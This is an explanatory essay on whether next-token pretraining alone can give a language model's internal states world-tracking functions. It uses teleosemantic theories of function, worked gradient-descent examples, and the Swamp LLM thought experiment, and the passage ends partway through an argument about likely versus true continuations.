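# Whether next-token pretraining alone gives language model states functions of tracking the world

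## What is a teleofunction, and what is next-token pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each piece of text that might come next. The first stage of building one is next-token pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the network until it predicts well across an enormous collection of writing. The result is a base model, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are base models that have had further training. Philosophers have begun to ask whether the activity inside these networks represents anything and, if so, what it represents, such as cities and governments or only words. Much of the discussion draws on teleosemantics, the family of theories on which what a state represents depends on what that state, or the system that makes or uses it, is supposed to do.

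Suppose a base model receives the words "The capital of Poland is" and gives its highest probability to "Warsaw". An internal state, meaning a pattern of activation inside the network, helped to produce that answer. The state's function might be to track Poland, in which case it is correct when Warsaw is the capital. Or its function might be to track only which words follow which, in which case it is correct when "Warsaw" is what usually follows a phrase like this one. A function is world-involving if its success depends on conditions outside language, such as where a government is based, and text-only if its success depends only on which words follow which. The dispute is over whether pretraining alone can give internal states world-involving functions.

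The model's output doesn't show whether its task is to name the capital or to give the likeliest next word, because people mostly write the truth about capitals, so both tasks usually call for the same word. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, separates the tasks by imagining that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków but the news hardly spreads. Most people still complete the sentence with "Warsaw", and so does the model, which hasn't been retrained. The model is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to give the likeliest next word. The network is identical under both descriptions, so something outside it must determine which task it has.

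### Functions and selection

Teleosemanticists explain representation in terms of functions. "Function" here means teleofunction, which is what a trait or state is supposed to do, as determined by past selection. On the standard account, the selected-effects theory, a thing's function is the past effect that explains why things of its kind persist.

The usual example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Both effects are reliable, and both are useful today, since doctors use the sound to check the heart. But only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts, because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood survived and had offspring with the same kind of heart. So pumping is the heart's function, and the sound is a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes the philosopher Karen Neander's more exact 1991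 definition of an organ's function. Roughly, it is whatever organs of that type did to help the organism's ancestors reproduce, provided that this help caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ.

A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning because it is still supposed to pump, whereas a stone that cannot pump is not malfunctioning. "Supposed to" here refers to a fact about history, not a moral requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such norms descriptive. Functions can also lapse. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but nobody thinks flippers are now supposed to fly, so some versions of the theory count only recent selection. Many theorists also count learning as a form of selection, and without that extension the theory would hardly apply to a trained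 network.

Because a system's functions depend on its history, two identical systems can differ in their functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this in its most awkward form in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the central paper in the debate. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained language model exactly. It would produce the same sentences but have no functions, so it could not count as getting Poland's capital right or wrong. Anyone who finds that verdict absurd has a reason to distrust the whole approach, and philosophers were raising the same objection with imaginary human duplicates long before language models existed.

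### From functions to representation

Theorists of representation appeal to functions mainly to explain how a representation can be wrong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a frog with a neural state caused by flies and sometimes by bees. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "fly or bee", and the frog can never be mistaken, because anything that causes the state counts as part of what it represents. If the state instead represents what it is supposed to respond to, and selection kept it for its connection with flies, then it is in error when a bee causes it.

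The human visual system provides a real example of misrepresentation. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond to edges in the scene. On the selected-effects theory, their function is to detect edges, because evolution retained them for responding to edges. In the Kanizsa illusion, three black discs with wedges cut out of them give the impression of a bright triangle, although most of its outline is missing from the page. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe neurons that respond to the missing edges as they would to real ones. This firing is a misrepresentation because the neurons are supposed to fire at edges, and they are firing where there is no edge.

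Functions also help to choose between conditions that usually occur together. A frog snaps at little black flying things, and in the frog's history most of those have been flies. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, asks which property caused frogs to keep the habit. They kept it because the specks were food, whatever their colour, so a snap that brings in an inedible black speck has failed. Similarly, true sentences about capitals tend to be frequent, and the teleosemantic question is whether truth or frequency explains why training kept the state that produces "Warsaw".

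In the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions from this tradition. An internal state is about something in the world when it stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and when a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire because fire causes smoke and the two reliably occur together. But the informational condition is too weak on its own, since every effect carries some information about its causes and would therefore count as a representation. This is why the account adds the selection condition, and also requires that the system use the information in producing its behaviour.

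Coelho Mollo and Millière think a network trained only on text can satisfy the informational condition. Writers observe, handle and measure things, or learn about them from others who have, and this shapes what they write. A long causal chain therefore connects those things to a model trained on the writing. Most people are connected to enriched uranium in a similarly indirect way, and they can think about it without ever having been near it. Williams sees a serious problem with this account, because people constantly use words when the things they name are absent, as when they talk about the past, the future, the merely possible or the fictional. The word "coconut" in a text is therefore poor evidence that a coconut was nearby. The problem seems less serious for "Warsaw". Whether a coconut is near the writer varies from one sentence to the next, but the location of Poland's government is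 a lasting fact that shapes many sentences, wherever their writers are. Even so, some sentences about Poland's capital don't reflect that fact, since histories of the sixteenth century name Kraków as the capital and a novelist can choose any city.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the informational condition is easier to meet and that the selection condition is the one in dispute. A state that carries information about Poland will usually also carry information about what people believe about Poland and about how often certain words follow others. To determine which of these the state represents, a teleosemanticist has to find out which information training selected it for carrying.

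*Etiological* functions come from a thing's history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference paper, proposes replacing them with "deployment functions", which don't depend on training history. A system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component's function is whatever it contributes to that end, even if the engineers don't know what the component does. Roman builders, for example, wanted concrete that would last in seawater, so on this view the minerals that made it durable had a function, although the builders didn't know which minerals those were. Similarly, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions would have the function of answering them, even if developers had trained it only to predict text. The proposal suits researchers who study the insides of models, because they mostly want to explain performance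 on present tasks. It is less suited to the older project of explaining how meaning arises from things that have none. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such an explanation is circular if its functions depend on somebody's intentions, which are already about things. The argument over pretraining has mostly been about historical functions, so it depends on the details of what pretraining does.

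### How next-token pretraining works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In Williams's example, a model might split "statistical relationship" into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and sends on a value called an *activation*. A large model has many billions of weights, which stay fixed while it processes a prompt, whereas the activations change with every input.

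In the Warsaw case, the state that might represent Poland is a pattern of activation, which exists only while the model is processing a sentence. Training changes the weights, so if it selects an internal state for anything, it does so indirectly, by changing the weights that produce that state whenever the model processes a suitable sentence.

What drives those alterations is the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. At each point in the training text the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that point is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that the writer actually used. The pretraining loss is the average of this quantity over all N tokens:

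L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so the expression after "log" is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. Suppose that after "The capital of Poland is" a half-trained model gives 0.60 to "Warsaw", 0.10 to "a", 0.05 to "Kraków" and spreads the remaining 0.25 over everything else. (The figures are invented, the logarithms are natural, and each city name counts as a single token.) If the text continues with "Warsaw", the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. The training algorithm, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. If repeated shifts raise the probability of "Warsaw" to 0.70, the loss falls to about 0.36, and a probability of 1 would bring it to zero. If the writer had mistakenly put "Kraków" instead, the loss would be −log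 0.05, or about 3.00, and the same procedure would make "Kraków" more probable, because the loss depends on which token appears in the text and not on which city is the capital.

Pretraining repeats this step over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. Millière and Buckner describe the resulting base model as a highly capable completion engine that is not much use to anyone, because it continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Preference fine-tuning is later training that makes the model more likely to give responses people judge better and less likely to give those they judge worse. The judges typically compare responses for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

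### Where philosophers stand

These questions about function are separate from questions about understanding, minds or consciousness. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model could have internal states with content, meaning states that represent something and can therefore be correct or incorrect, without understanding language or having a mind. For example, a single edge-detecting neuron in the visual cortex can represent an edge, but nobody supposes that it understands edges. Function is also separate from skill, since a base model might answer every question about capitals correctly using states whose functions are entirely text-only. Training a model to predict tokens shapes what it can do, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call that inference the "redescription fallacy".

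In their 2026 Brains Blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining is at least sometimes enough to give internal states world-involving functions. They make this claim "more tentatively" than their claim about fine-tuning, and find it most plausible where strict rules govern the text. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the state of the board, because doing so helps it predict the next move.

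A contrary position is that pretraining never gives a model's states functions of tracking the world, so any such functions must come from fine-tuning. Millière and Buckner accept its starting point, that next-token prediction initially seems like the wrong sort of objective to give a state the function of carrying information about the world. Williams provides much of the argument for this position. Pretraining reinforces a disposition to produce probable continuations whether or not they are true, whereas human ratings can favour an answer because it is true. But Williams does not accept the full position, and allows that a pretrained model might represent the real capitals of countries in order to work out the likely word.

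Another view is that fine-tuning adds nothing essential. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) takes this view of current techniques because they control a model's output without much altering its internal representations, though it presents this as a belief, without a supporting measurement. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, quoted by Coelho Mollo and Millière, finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a system's states are about anything. An optimist about pretraining may hold this view because they think the important functions are in place before fine-tuning begins, and a thoroughgoing sceptic may hold it because they think neither kind of training connects a model to anything beyond the text.

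## Does training by gradient descent count as selection?

The two sides disagree about whether pretraining gives a model's states world-involving or text-only functions, but both assume that it gives them some function. On the selected-effects theory, pretraining can do so only if it is a kind of selection.

Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call it "less clear" that language models undergo the relevant kind of selection than that they undergo something like learning. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), a conference paper, argues that philosophers have not examined the selection requirement closely enough. It still concludes that the states of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, so it mainly disputes the claim that training selects states for tracking the world. Whether training selects at all depends on what happens to a weight during training.

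### One weight, one update

The half-trained model described earlier gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.60 after "The capital of Poland is". Suppose one unit near the end of the network has an activation of 2 on this prompt, and a weight of 0.5 connects it to the score for "Warsaw". The network multiplies the two numbers, so the unit adds 1 to that score. A standard formula then turns the scores of all the tokens into probabilities.

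The text continues with "Warsaw", and the training algorithm works backwards from the loss to find a *gradient* for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew. For this weight the gradient is (0.60 − 1) × 2, or −0.8. It is negative because a larger weight would lower the loss. The algorithm then applies a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

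The learning rate sets the size of the steps. If it is 0.001, the weight moves from 0.5 to 0.5008, and this change alone raises the probability of "Warsaw" to about 0.6004. The same unit has a weight leading to "Kraków", which had a probability of 0.05. The gradient there is 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, so that weight falls by 0.0001. If the unit had been inactive on this prompt, both gradients would have been zero and neither weight would have moved.

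*What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) describes gradient steps as a way of selecting features, because the gradient strengthens the paths from features that correlate with the right answer. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) compares the loss to a simple fitness landscape, in which each setting of the weights has a height and training moves downhill. But the selected-effects theory requires that a weight be there because of what it does, so movement towards better predictions is not enough.

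Under the rule above, a weight that never affects the loss has a gradient of zero, so it keeps its starting value. Training changes harmful weights and leaves both useful and idle ones in place. A useful weight's survival is therefore not evidence that its usefulness preserved it, since it would have survived even if it had been idle.

Many developers add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

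new weight = old weight − learning rate × (gradient + decay × old weight)

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies an idle weight by 0.9999 (1 − 0.001 × 0.1). The weight halves in about 6,900 steps (ln 2 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 6,931). If it starts at 0.5, it falls below 0.0005 after ten halvings, or about 69,000 steps.

Decay shrinks the useful weight as well, by 0.00005 a step when it stands at 0.5. But the single sentence about Warsaw added 0.0008, which makes up for sixteen steps of decay. The weight holds steady at 0.5 if its gradient averages −0.05, because the two terms in the brackets then cancel. If it stopped helping with prediction, its gradient would go to zero and it would start to halve like the idle one. (Real training runs vary the learning rate and rescale the gradients, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.)

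This does look like persistence because of an effect. Two weights start at 0.5, one shrinks to almost zero, and the other remains because it lowered the loss. The explanation has the same form as the one for hearts.

It would be strange, though, if whether a model's states have functions depended entirely on weight decay. Developers could train two models on the same text, one with decay and one without, and get nearly the same behaviour from both. A theorist who considered only why weights persist might have to give functions to the first model's states and deny them to the second's. The obvious solution is to count the process that formed a weight as well as the process that preserved it. Even without decay, a useful weight reached its value because changing it in that direction improved the model's predictions.

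### Learning as a stabilising process

Nicholas Shea's theory takes this approach. As Williams explains it, an outcome counts as successful if outcomes of that kind helped in the past to create or reinforce the disposition that produces it. Shea describes three processes that can do this. Natural selection stabilises a disposition to find food when animals that have it leave more offspring. A disposition can also help a single organism persist, as when finding food keeps an animal alive and so preserves its food-finding habits. The third process is learning from feedback, in which an animal repeats what has brought it food before.

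Pretraining fits learning from feedback, with the loss as the feedback. It fits contribution to persistence poorly, at least during training, because naming Warsaw correctly does not keep the network in existence. That could change later if a company keeps a model that customers like and deletes one that they don't. Coelho Mollo and Millière, relying on Shea, say that learning may be enough to supply the history that a representation needs, whether or not we call it selection.

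In pretraining, the loss depends on what the model predicted, and the loss changes the weights. One might object that an animal's behaviour usually brings about the feedback it gets, as when a rat presses a lever and food arrives, while a base model's prediction doesn't bring about the next word, which somebody wrote long before. This difference may matter a good deal to what the model's states are supposed to track, but it is a weaker reason for denying that they are supposed to do anything.

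### Selection without rivals

Other theorists require more than feedback. The philosopher Justin Garson holds that a trait's function is an activity that contributed to its differential reproduction, or its differential retention, within a population. "Differential" means that some members did better than others because of the activity. Including retention lets the theory cover the developing brain, which keeps some connections between neurons and eliminates others, although connections don't have offspring. The population requirement excludes cases like a beach where hard rocks outlast soft ones. Nobody thinks a rock's hardness has a function, and Garson explains that the rocks don't form a population because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting.

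Gradient descent looks like a poor candidate for selection by this standard because it repeatedly adjusts a single model. The training run has no competing models, and no variant dies out when the algorithm changes a weight from 0.5 to 0.5008.

A population might still exist at another scale. Developers train many models, discard most and copy the good ones, which is differential reproduction in a fairly literal sense. But that process selects whole models, and it is hard to see how it could give a particular function to one internal state among millions. The patterns of weights inside a network are a more promising candidate. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent in very large networks as amplifying the patterns that reduce error and diminishing the others, much as natural selection refines traits in a population.

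Garson's account requires those patterns to affect one another's chances, and the Warsaw example suggests that they do. Suppose a second unit also has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 leading to "Warsaw". While the probability of "Warsaw" is 0.60, the weight's gradient is −0.8 and the weight grows. If other units improve until the probability reaches 0.98, the gradient is only (0.98 − 1) × 2, or −0.04. Decay contributes 0.05, so the weight now shrinks, even though the unit's activation is still 2. The units compete to correct the same error, and the other units' improvement has left less of it for this one to correct.

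The competition is mild. Weight decay rarely eliminates all but one competitor, and units that respond to the same prompts usually each contribute in proportion to how strongly they respond. It is also unclear how to count the competitors, since one weight can belong to many overlapping patterns, whereas a developing brain has separate connections that it keeps or loses. So Garson's theory can probably accommodate pretraining, but only by treating parts of one network as a population, which a strict reader of the theory could reject.

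In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that selection doesn't need a population, whereas philosophers of biology such as Elliott Sober hold that natural selection is "intrinsically population level". Arthur's model, adapted from Richard Dawkins and Karen Neander, is a single lock that never reproduces. It has 23 wheels of letters that have to spell one particular phrase. Random guessing at one attempt a second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes.

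Arthur says that a system undergoes cumulative selection when its features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones shortly before it. These conditions exclude something like Garson's beach for a different reason. Weathering granite loses its softer minerals and keeps its quartz, but this only filters what was already there and generates nothing new to build on. Training a network does build on earlier steps, and Arthur includes neural networks among his examples of cumulative selection. The condition of random variation is harder to apply. A network's starting weights and the order of its training text are random, but the training step from 0.5 to 0.5008 was calculated.

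### Does it matter that the changes aren't random?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights is whatever role it played in reducing the loss. The crucial difference from natural selection, in their view, is that mutations are random while updates to weights aren't. They argue that teleosemantics can ignore this difference, because in both cases an optimisation process supplies a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

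They seem right that randomness doesn't matter here. It matters to Darwin's theory because it shows how organisms can become well adapted without anyone planning it. The selected-effects theory instead explains why a trait persists once it exists. Even if mutations had always been biased towards better hearts, animals would still have hearts because hearts pump blood.

Their appeal to a goal is weaker. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl minimises its height in the same sense that training minimises the loss, yet a marble stuck halfway down hasn't malfunctioned. So optimisation alone can't give something a function. The selected-effects theory needs the more specific claim that parts of the system are there because of their effects.

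The calculation raises a difficulty for that claim. Natural selection keeps variants that have already succeeded, whereas gradient descent calculates that a slightly larger weight would do better and makes the change before the network has ever run with that value. The new value has no past effects, so they can't explain why it is there. It acquires a history over the following steps, since each one measures how the current weight affects the loss and tends to reverse a change that has increased it. The function would then come from the thousands of updates in which the algorithm could have moved the weight elsewhere and didn't. On this reading, Goldstein and Levinstein's conclusion still holds, but their argument for it needs repair. Their reply also doesn't weaken Garson's requirement, because one can accept that mutations needn't be random and still insist on rivals.

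### States that never occurred in training

All of this concerns weights, whereas the states in dispute are temporary patterns of activation. Goldstein and Levinstein propose that activations refer to things in the world, but when they turn to teleosemantics they assign functions to configurations of weights, which leaves a gap in their account.

Evolution preserves genes, while the firing of a neuron in the visual cortex lasts only an instant. The firing can still have a function, because evolution selected a mechanism that produces firings of that kind, and functions belong to kinds. A language model's states are also brief, but a model may have been in much the same state thousands of times during training, whenever a sentence concerned Poland, and gradient descent kept the weights that produced it because the state was useful.

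That covers states that recur. But people often give models new sentences, and some of the resulting activation patterns may be unlike any that occurred in training. Such a state has no history of its own, so if functions require a history, it appears to have no function and couldn't represent anything.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the idea of a *derived function* for cases of this sort. Her best-known example is the chameleon, whose ancestors survived because a mechanism in their skin matched their colour to whatever they were sitting on. The mechanism's function is therefore to produce a match. If a chameleon sits on a surface that no chameleon has ever touched, its skin may take on a pattern that has never existed before. That pattern is still supposed to match the surface, because it comes from a mechanism whose function is to produce matches. If the skin turns brown on a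 green surface, something has gone wrong, even though no earlier chameleon ever sat on that surface.

The same reasoning applies to a language model if training has selected a mechanism with a general function. Suppose some set of weights has the function of producing, for any country the text mentions, a state that corresponds to that country. If someone then types a new sentence that mentions Poland, the resulting state has the derived function of corresponding to Poland, and a state that corresponded to Portugal would be an error.

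A new state with a derived function gets that function from a mechanism, so it can be about Poland only if the mechanism's job concerns countries. If the job is to match states to patterns of words, the new state's function will concern words. The model must also have such a mechanism. If it handled each familiar phrase with a separate memorised rule, a new state would have nothing to derive a function from. Researchers can examine a model's internals to investigate whether it has a general mechanism.

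### Functions from designers and from present organisation

Anyone who finds this too strained might look to design instead, since artefacts often seem to get their functions from the people who make them. The first corkscrew was meant to pull corks before it had pulled any. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do, because so many design choices go into them.

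Intentions can also determine what an output refers to when nobody foresaw that output. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. An automatic message from a bank, addressed to "Samuel", refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. A chain connects the message to somebody who deliberately entered the name.

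Developers' intentions are too general to settle the dispute over pretraining. Developers intend the whole model to predict text or to be the raw material for a useful chatbot, and most of them don't know that a given internal state exists. Two teams could also run the same pretraining, one hoping for a store of facts about the world and the other studying patterns in English. Their models would then differ in function even though their weights and training histories were identical. Some will find that acceptable, since people think about tools this way, but it makes function a poor guide to what pretraining itself contributes. Basing functions on intentions is also circular as an account of where meaning comes from, as basing them on deployment is.

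Other theories define function without appealing to history or intention. The philosopher Robert Cummins argues that a part's function is whatever it now contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to circulation, regardless of what happened to earlier hearts. This account fits the way researchers study neural networks, by intervening on a component and seeing which ability gets worse.

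Defining a state's function as its contribution to a capacity of the system makes it hard to account for error, which was the main reason for introducing functions. A diseased heart that can't pump contributes nothing to circulation, so it is hard to say on this account why the heart is still supposed to pump. The account also lets the analyst choose which capacity to consider. A base model can name capitals and predict words, and the same state contributes to both capacities. Some theorists narrow the choice by requiring that the parts help to maintain the system that maintains them, as a heart keeps alive the body that feeds it. Animals meet this requirement, but a trained model doesn't, because its weights are stored unchanged on a disk and answering prompts does nothing to preserve them.

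### The Swamp LLM

These theories disagree about what Coelho Mollo and Millière call the Swamp LLM, a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. The name comes from Swampman, a 1987 thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate walks and talks as Davidson does, but nothing in it has a history of evolution or learning, so standard teleosemantic theories imply that it has no thoughts about anything. Many philosophers can't accept this. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that, in an informal survey of colleagues who favoured naturalistic theories of mind, Swampman was the biggest obstacle to their adopting teleosemantics.

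If a small model has a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, the chance of hitting the right combination by coincidence is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion, a number with nearly five billion digits. The case is useful because it changes only the model's history.

On the selected-effects theory, the Swamp LLM's states have no functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare its output to words that ants happen to trace in sand, which mean something only to a person who reads them. This verdict is easier to accept than the same verdict about Swampman, because few people are firmly convinced that a language model means anything. Another reason for the verdict is that a weight in the trained model may be 0.5 because that value improved the model's predictions, while the same weight in the Swamp LLM has that value only by luck.

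The Swamp LLM could acquire functions later. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents Shea's theory as a useful response to Swampman because it relaxes the demand for an evolutionary past. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that Swampman's states can come to have content if the kind of process that confers functions explains why the underlying structures are still there. This would happen to the Swamp LLM if someone kept training it with weight decay. Its predictions are already good, so the useful weights would hardly move, while the idle ones would halve every 6,900 steps. Before long, the useful weights would still be there because they were useful. If the model only answered prompts, without further training, its weights would stay the same whether its answers were good or bad, so on this view it would never acquire functions from answering them.

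If functions come from designers' intentions, the Swamp LLM also starts with none, since nobody designed it. But on the version of this theory that appeals to deployment, it would gain a function as soon as a company found it and used it to answer questions. On Cummins's account, the Swamp LLM has all the functions of its trained twin from the moment it comes into existence, because the two have the same parts doing the same things.

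Ordinary copies of a trained model can still have selected functions. The model that answers a user's question is almost always a copy of the file that training produced, and its own weights were never updated. But engineers copied the original because it performed well, so the copy's weights have their values because of what those values did in training. A selected-effects theorist can treat the copy as the original's descendant, much as biologists treat a newborn's heart as a descendant of earlier hearts.

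## Why might pretraining give internal states functions concerning only text?

Even if gradient descent is a kind of selection, it may select a model's states only for helping the model handle text. The simplest argument for this starts from the task a base model performs.

### Prediction as a task within language

Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, argued that language models cannot represent the everyday objects and properties that people talk about, because the only tasks these models perform are linguistic. Grindrod reports that Butlin has since changed this view. The original argument goes roughly like this:

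1. An internal state represents something only if it has a function concerning that thing.
2. The functions of a system's states depend on what information the system needs in order to perform its own function.
3. A base model's function is to continue text in a probable way.
4. Continuing text in a probable way requires information only about language.
5. So a base model's states represent only language.

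The argument rests on what counts as success for a model, not on its input. Butlin compares base models with a medical chatbot that questions patients and recommends treatment. Both receive only text, but the chatbot succeeds only if its diagnosis fits the patient, so a state that tracks whether there is a red patch on the patient's calf is useful to it. GPT-3, the 2020 base model that Butlin discusses, succeeds if it produces a probable next word. For that it needs to register which words are in the prompt, what order they come in and what tends to follow them, so information about the word "rash" is useful to it but information about rashes apparently isn't.

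One objection is that GPT-3 was already good at trivia, correctly answering 64.3% of the questions on one test with nothing in the prompt to help it. Butlin replies that probable sequences of words are correlated with facts. If asked who was king of England immediately before John, the model could answer "Richard I" because one of its states represents the order of succession, or because one represents that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Butlin favours the second explanation, arguing that we should expect such a model to repeat common misconceptions.

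The fact that a model repeats a common misconception is weak evidence that its internal states have functions concerning only text. People who think Sydney is the capital of Australia also repeat a common misconception, because they have a false belief about Australia. A model could make the same mistake either by misrepresenting Australia or by accurately tracking what people write about it.

Butlin's distinction between two kinds of function offers a reply to another objection, that a base model has a function concerning history because people can use it to answer questions about history. An artefact's *proper* function is the intended performance that guided how its maker shaped it, while an *expedient* function is a use that had no influence on its form, such as opening paint tins with a screwdriver. Butlin holds that only proper functions determine what a system's states represent, so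 using GPT-3 for trivia after it has been trained doesn't affect what its states represent.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects this restriction. On its account, deployment functions come from how people use a system now, so a part malfunctions when it fails to make its usual contribution to that use, whatever happened in training. If that is right, a base model could have states about English kings, but those states would get their functions from people's use of the model. Pretraining would only have made the model suitable for that use.

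The more vulnerable step is the claim that prediction requires information only about language. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that we can infer little about how a model achieves a training objective from the objective itself. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) gives a reason to think that models need more than a record of which words followed which. Some people can complete Shakespeare's "tell the face thou ____" with "viewest" because they remember the sonnet. A model with unlimited memory could do the same for its whole corpus, but most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text. They have to guess the rest, and Søgaard argues that guessing well in both sonnets and physics textbooks requires semantics. The model need not learn semantics deliberately, as long as some settings of the weights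 provide it and a model that happens to reach them predicts better.

How much this establishes depends on what "semantics" means. Søgaard distinguishes *inferential* semantics, the relations between pieces of text, from *referential* semantics, the relations between text and the world. A model with limited memory can save space by using the connection between buying a car and buying a vehicle, because it then needn't store every sentence about cars separately. But that connection could be a relation between the words "car" and "vehicle". So limited memory is a reason to think that a model does more than store phrases, but all its states could still concern language. To refute Butlin's original argument, a defender of pretraining has to show that tracking the world is itself a good way to predict text.

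Søgaard also objects to the sharp division between base models and chatbots. Suppose developers fine-tune a copy of a base model, but the copy already does so well by the new standard that none of its weights change. The copy and the original are identical, yet the view implies that only the fine-tuned copy can have states about the world. Søgaard thinks this quickly leads to absurd results, since developers constantly copy models and back them up.

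Anyone who bases functions on history already accepts that identical systems can differ in function, as the Swamp LLM does from its trained twin. The histories in Søgaard's case also differ in a way that should matter to a selected-effects theorist. Fine-tuning would have changed the copy's weights if its answers had been worse, whereas nothing tested the original's answers in that way. Natural selection keeps hearts working well in much the same way, by removing variants that do worse.

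### A language whose words refer to nothing

Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a corpus in an *uninterpreted* language, meaning one whose words refer to nothing. The argument can take this form:

1. A model could learn to predict text in an uninterpreted language.
2. Its states would have no world-involving functions, because the text would not be about anything.
3. Pretraining on English uses the same procedure and the same measure of success.
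4. So prediction doesn't require world-involving functions, and pretraining on English gives us no reason to attribute them.

Suppose a program invents 200 nonsense names, pairs each with another nonsense name at random, and prints thousands of sentences such as "The blick of Podra is Wem". Developers then train a network on these sentences. If the network gives "Wem" a probability of 0.60 after "The blick of Podra is", training computes the loss and the updates just as it did for "Warsaw", even though Poland exists and Podra doesn't.

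The argument shows that the prediction objective alone cannot supply a world-involving function. Pretraining on English still might, because what a learning rule selects for depends on the environment in which it operates. For example, two rats that learn in exactly the same way might be kept in different cages. In one cage a light comes on shortly before food arrives, and in the other it comes on shortly before a shock. Each rat develops a state that responds to the light, and it is natural to say that the first rat's state has the function of signalling food and the second rat's has the function of signalling danger. A rat in a third cage, where nothing follows the light, would learn neither, but that is not evidence about what the first rat's state is for.

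Unlike those in the nonsense corpus, the regularities in real corpora often come from facts about the world. "Warsaw" follows "The capital of Poland is" largely because Poland's government is in Warsaw and people have reasons to write about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the arrangement of words often reflects the arrangement of things, which linguists call *diagrammatic iconicity*. In "Veni, vidi, vici" (I came, I saw, I conquered), the order of the verbs matches the order of the events. Words for closely related things tend to appear near each other, and a sentence such as "If you study hard, you will pass the exam" uses a subordinate clause to express a condition. A model trained on enough such text therefore has access to information about the world through these patterns.

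Even the nonsense corpus, whose language is uninterpreted, has causes outside the text. The program that generates it keeps a table of pairs, and "Wem" follows "Podra" because of an entry in that table. A state in the network could conceivably track that entry, although the word "Wem" doesn't refer to it. So Grindrod's case doesn't separate text from the world as cleanly as it first appears to.

The state that produces "Warsaw" would have been equally useful for predicting the same text even if Poland had never existed, as a defender of the argument can still point out. But a similar point applies to animals. Suppose an animal grows up wearing a headset that shows only computer-generated scenes. If its visual neurons develop through learning, they might end up just like those of a normal animal, although it has never seen a real edge. This wouldn't show that a normal animal's neurons represent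 only patterns of light in the eye.

The comparison is imperfect. A normal animal's edge detectors help it avoid real obstacles, whereas pretraining favours a base model's states only for helping to match text, wherever the text came from. The uninterpreted language doesn't establish that this difference matters. Establishing that requires an argument about the causes of learning.

Grindrod thinks a model's sentences can still be meaningful, because they belong to a language whose conventions already give its words their meanings.

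### Likely words and true words

Williams examines what causes pretraining to strengthen one disposition over another. The argument starts from Shea's account of success:

1. A system's task is to produce outcomes of the kind that stabilised its dispositions.
2. In pretraining, what stabilises a disposition is the probability of a word given the words before it.
3. Pretraining therefore doesn't select against a false continuation that is more probable than the true one.
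4. So a base model's task is to produce probable continuations, whether or not they are true.

In Williams's example of Poland's capital moving to Kraków, nobody retrains the model. The point is clearer if developers do. Suppose they collect new text after the move and find that 95% of writers still complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model currently gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.60, and a unit with an activation of 2 has a weight leading to it. Averaged over these sentences, the gradient for that weight is

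gradient = (p − q) × activation

where p is the model's probability for "Warsaw" and q is the proportion of writers who use it. With q at 0.95 the gradient is −0.70, so at a learning rate of 0.001 the weight rises by 0.0007. The same formula covers the other possibilities, including one in which the capital stays where it is but a hoax persuades nearly everybody that it has moved.

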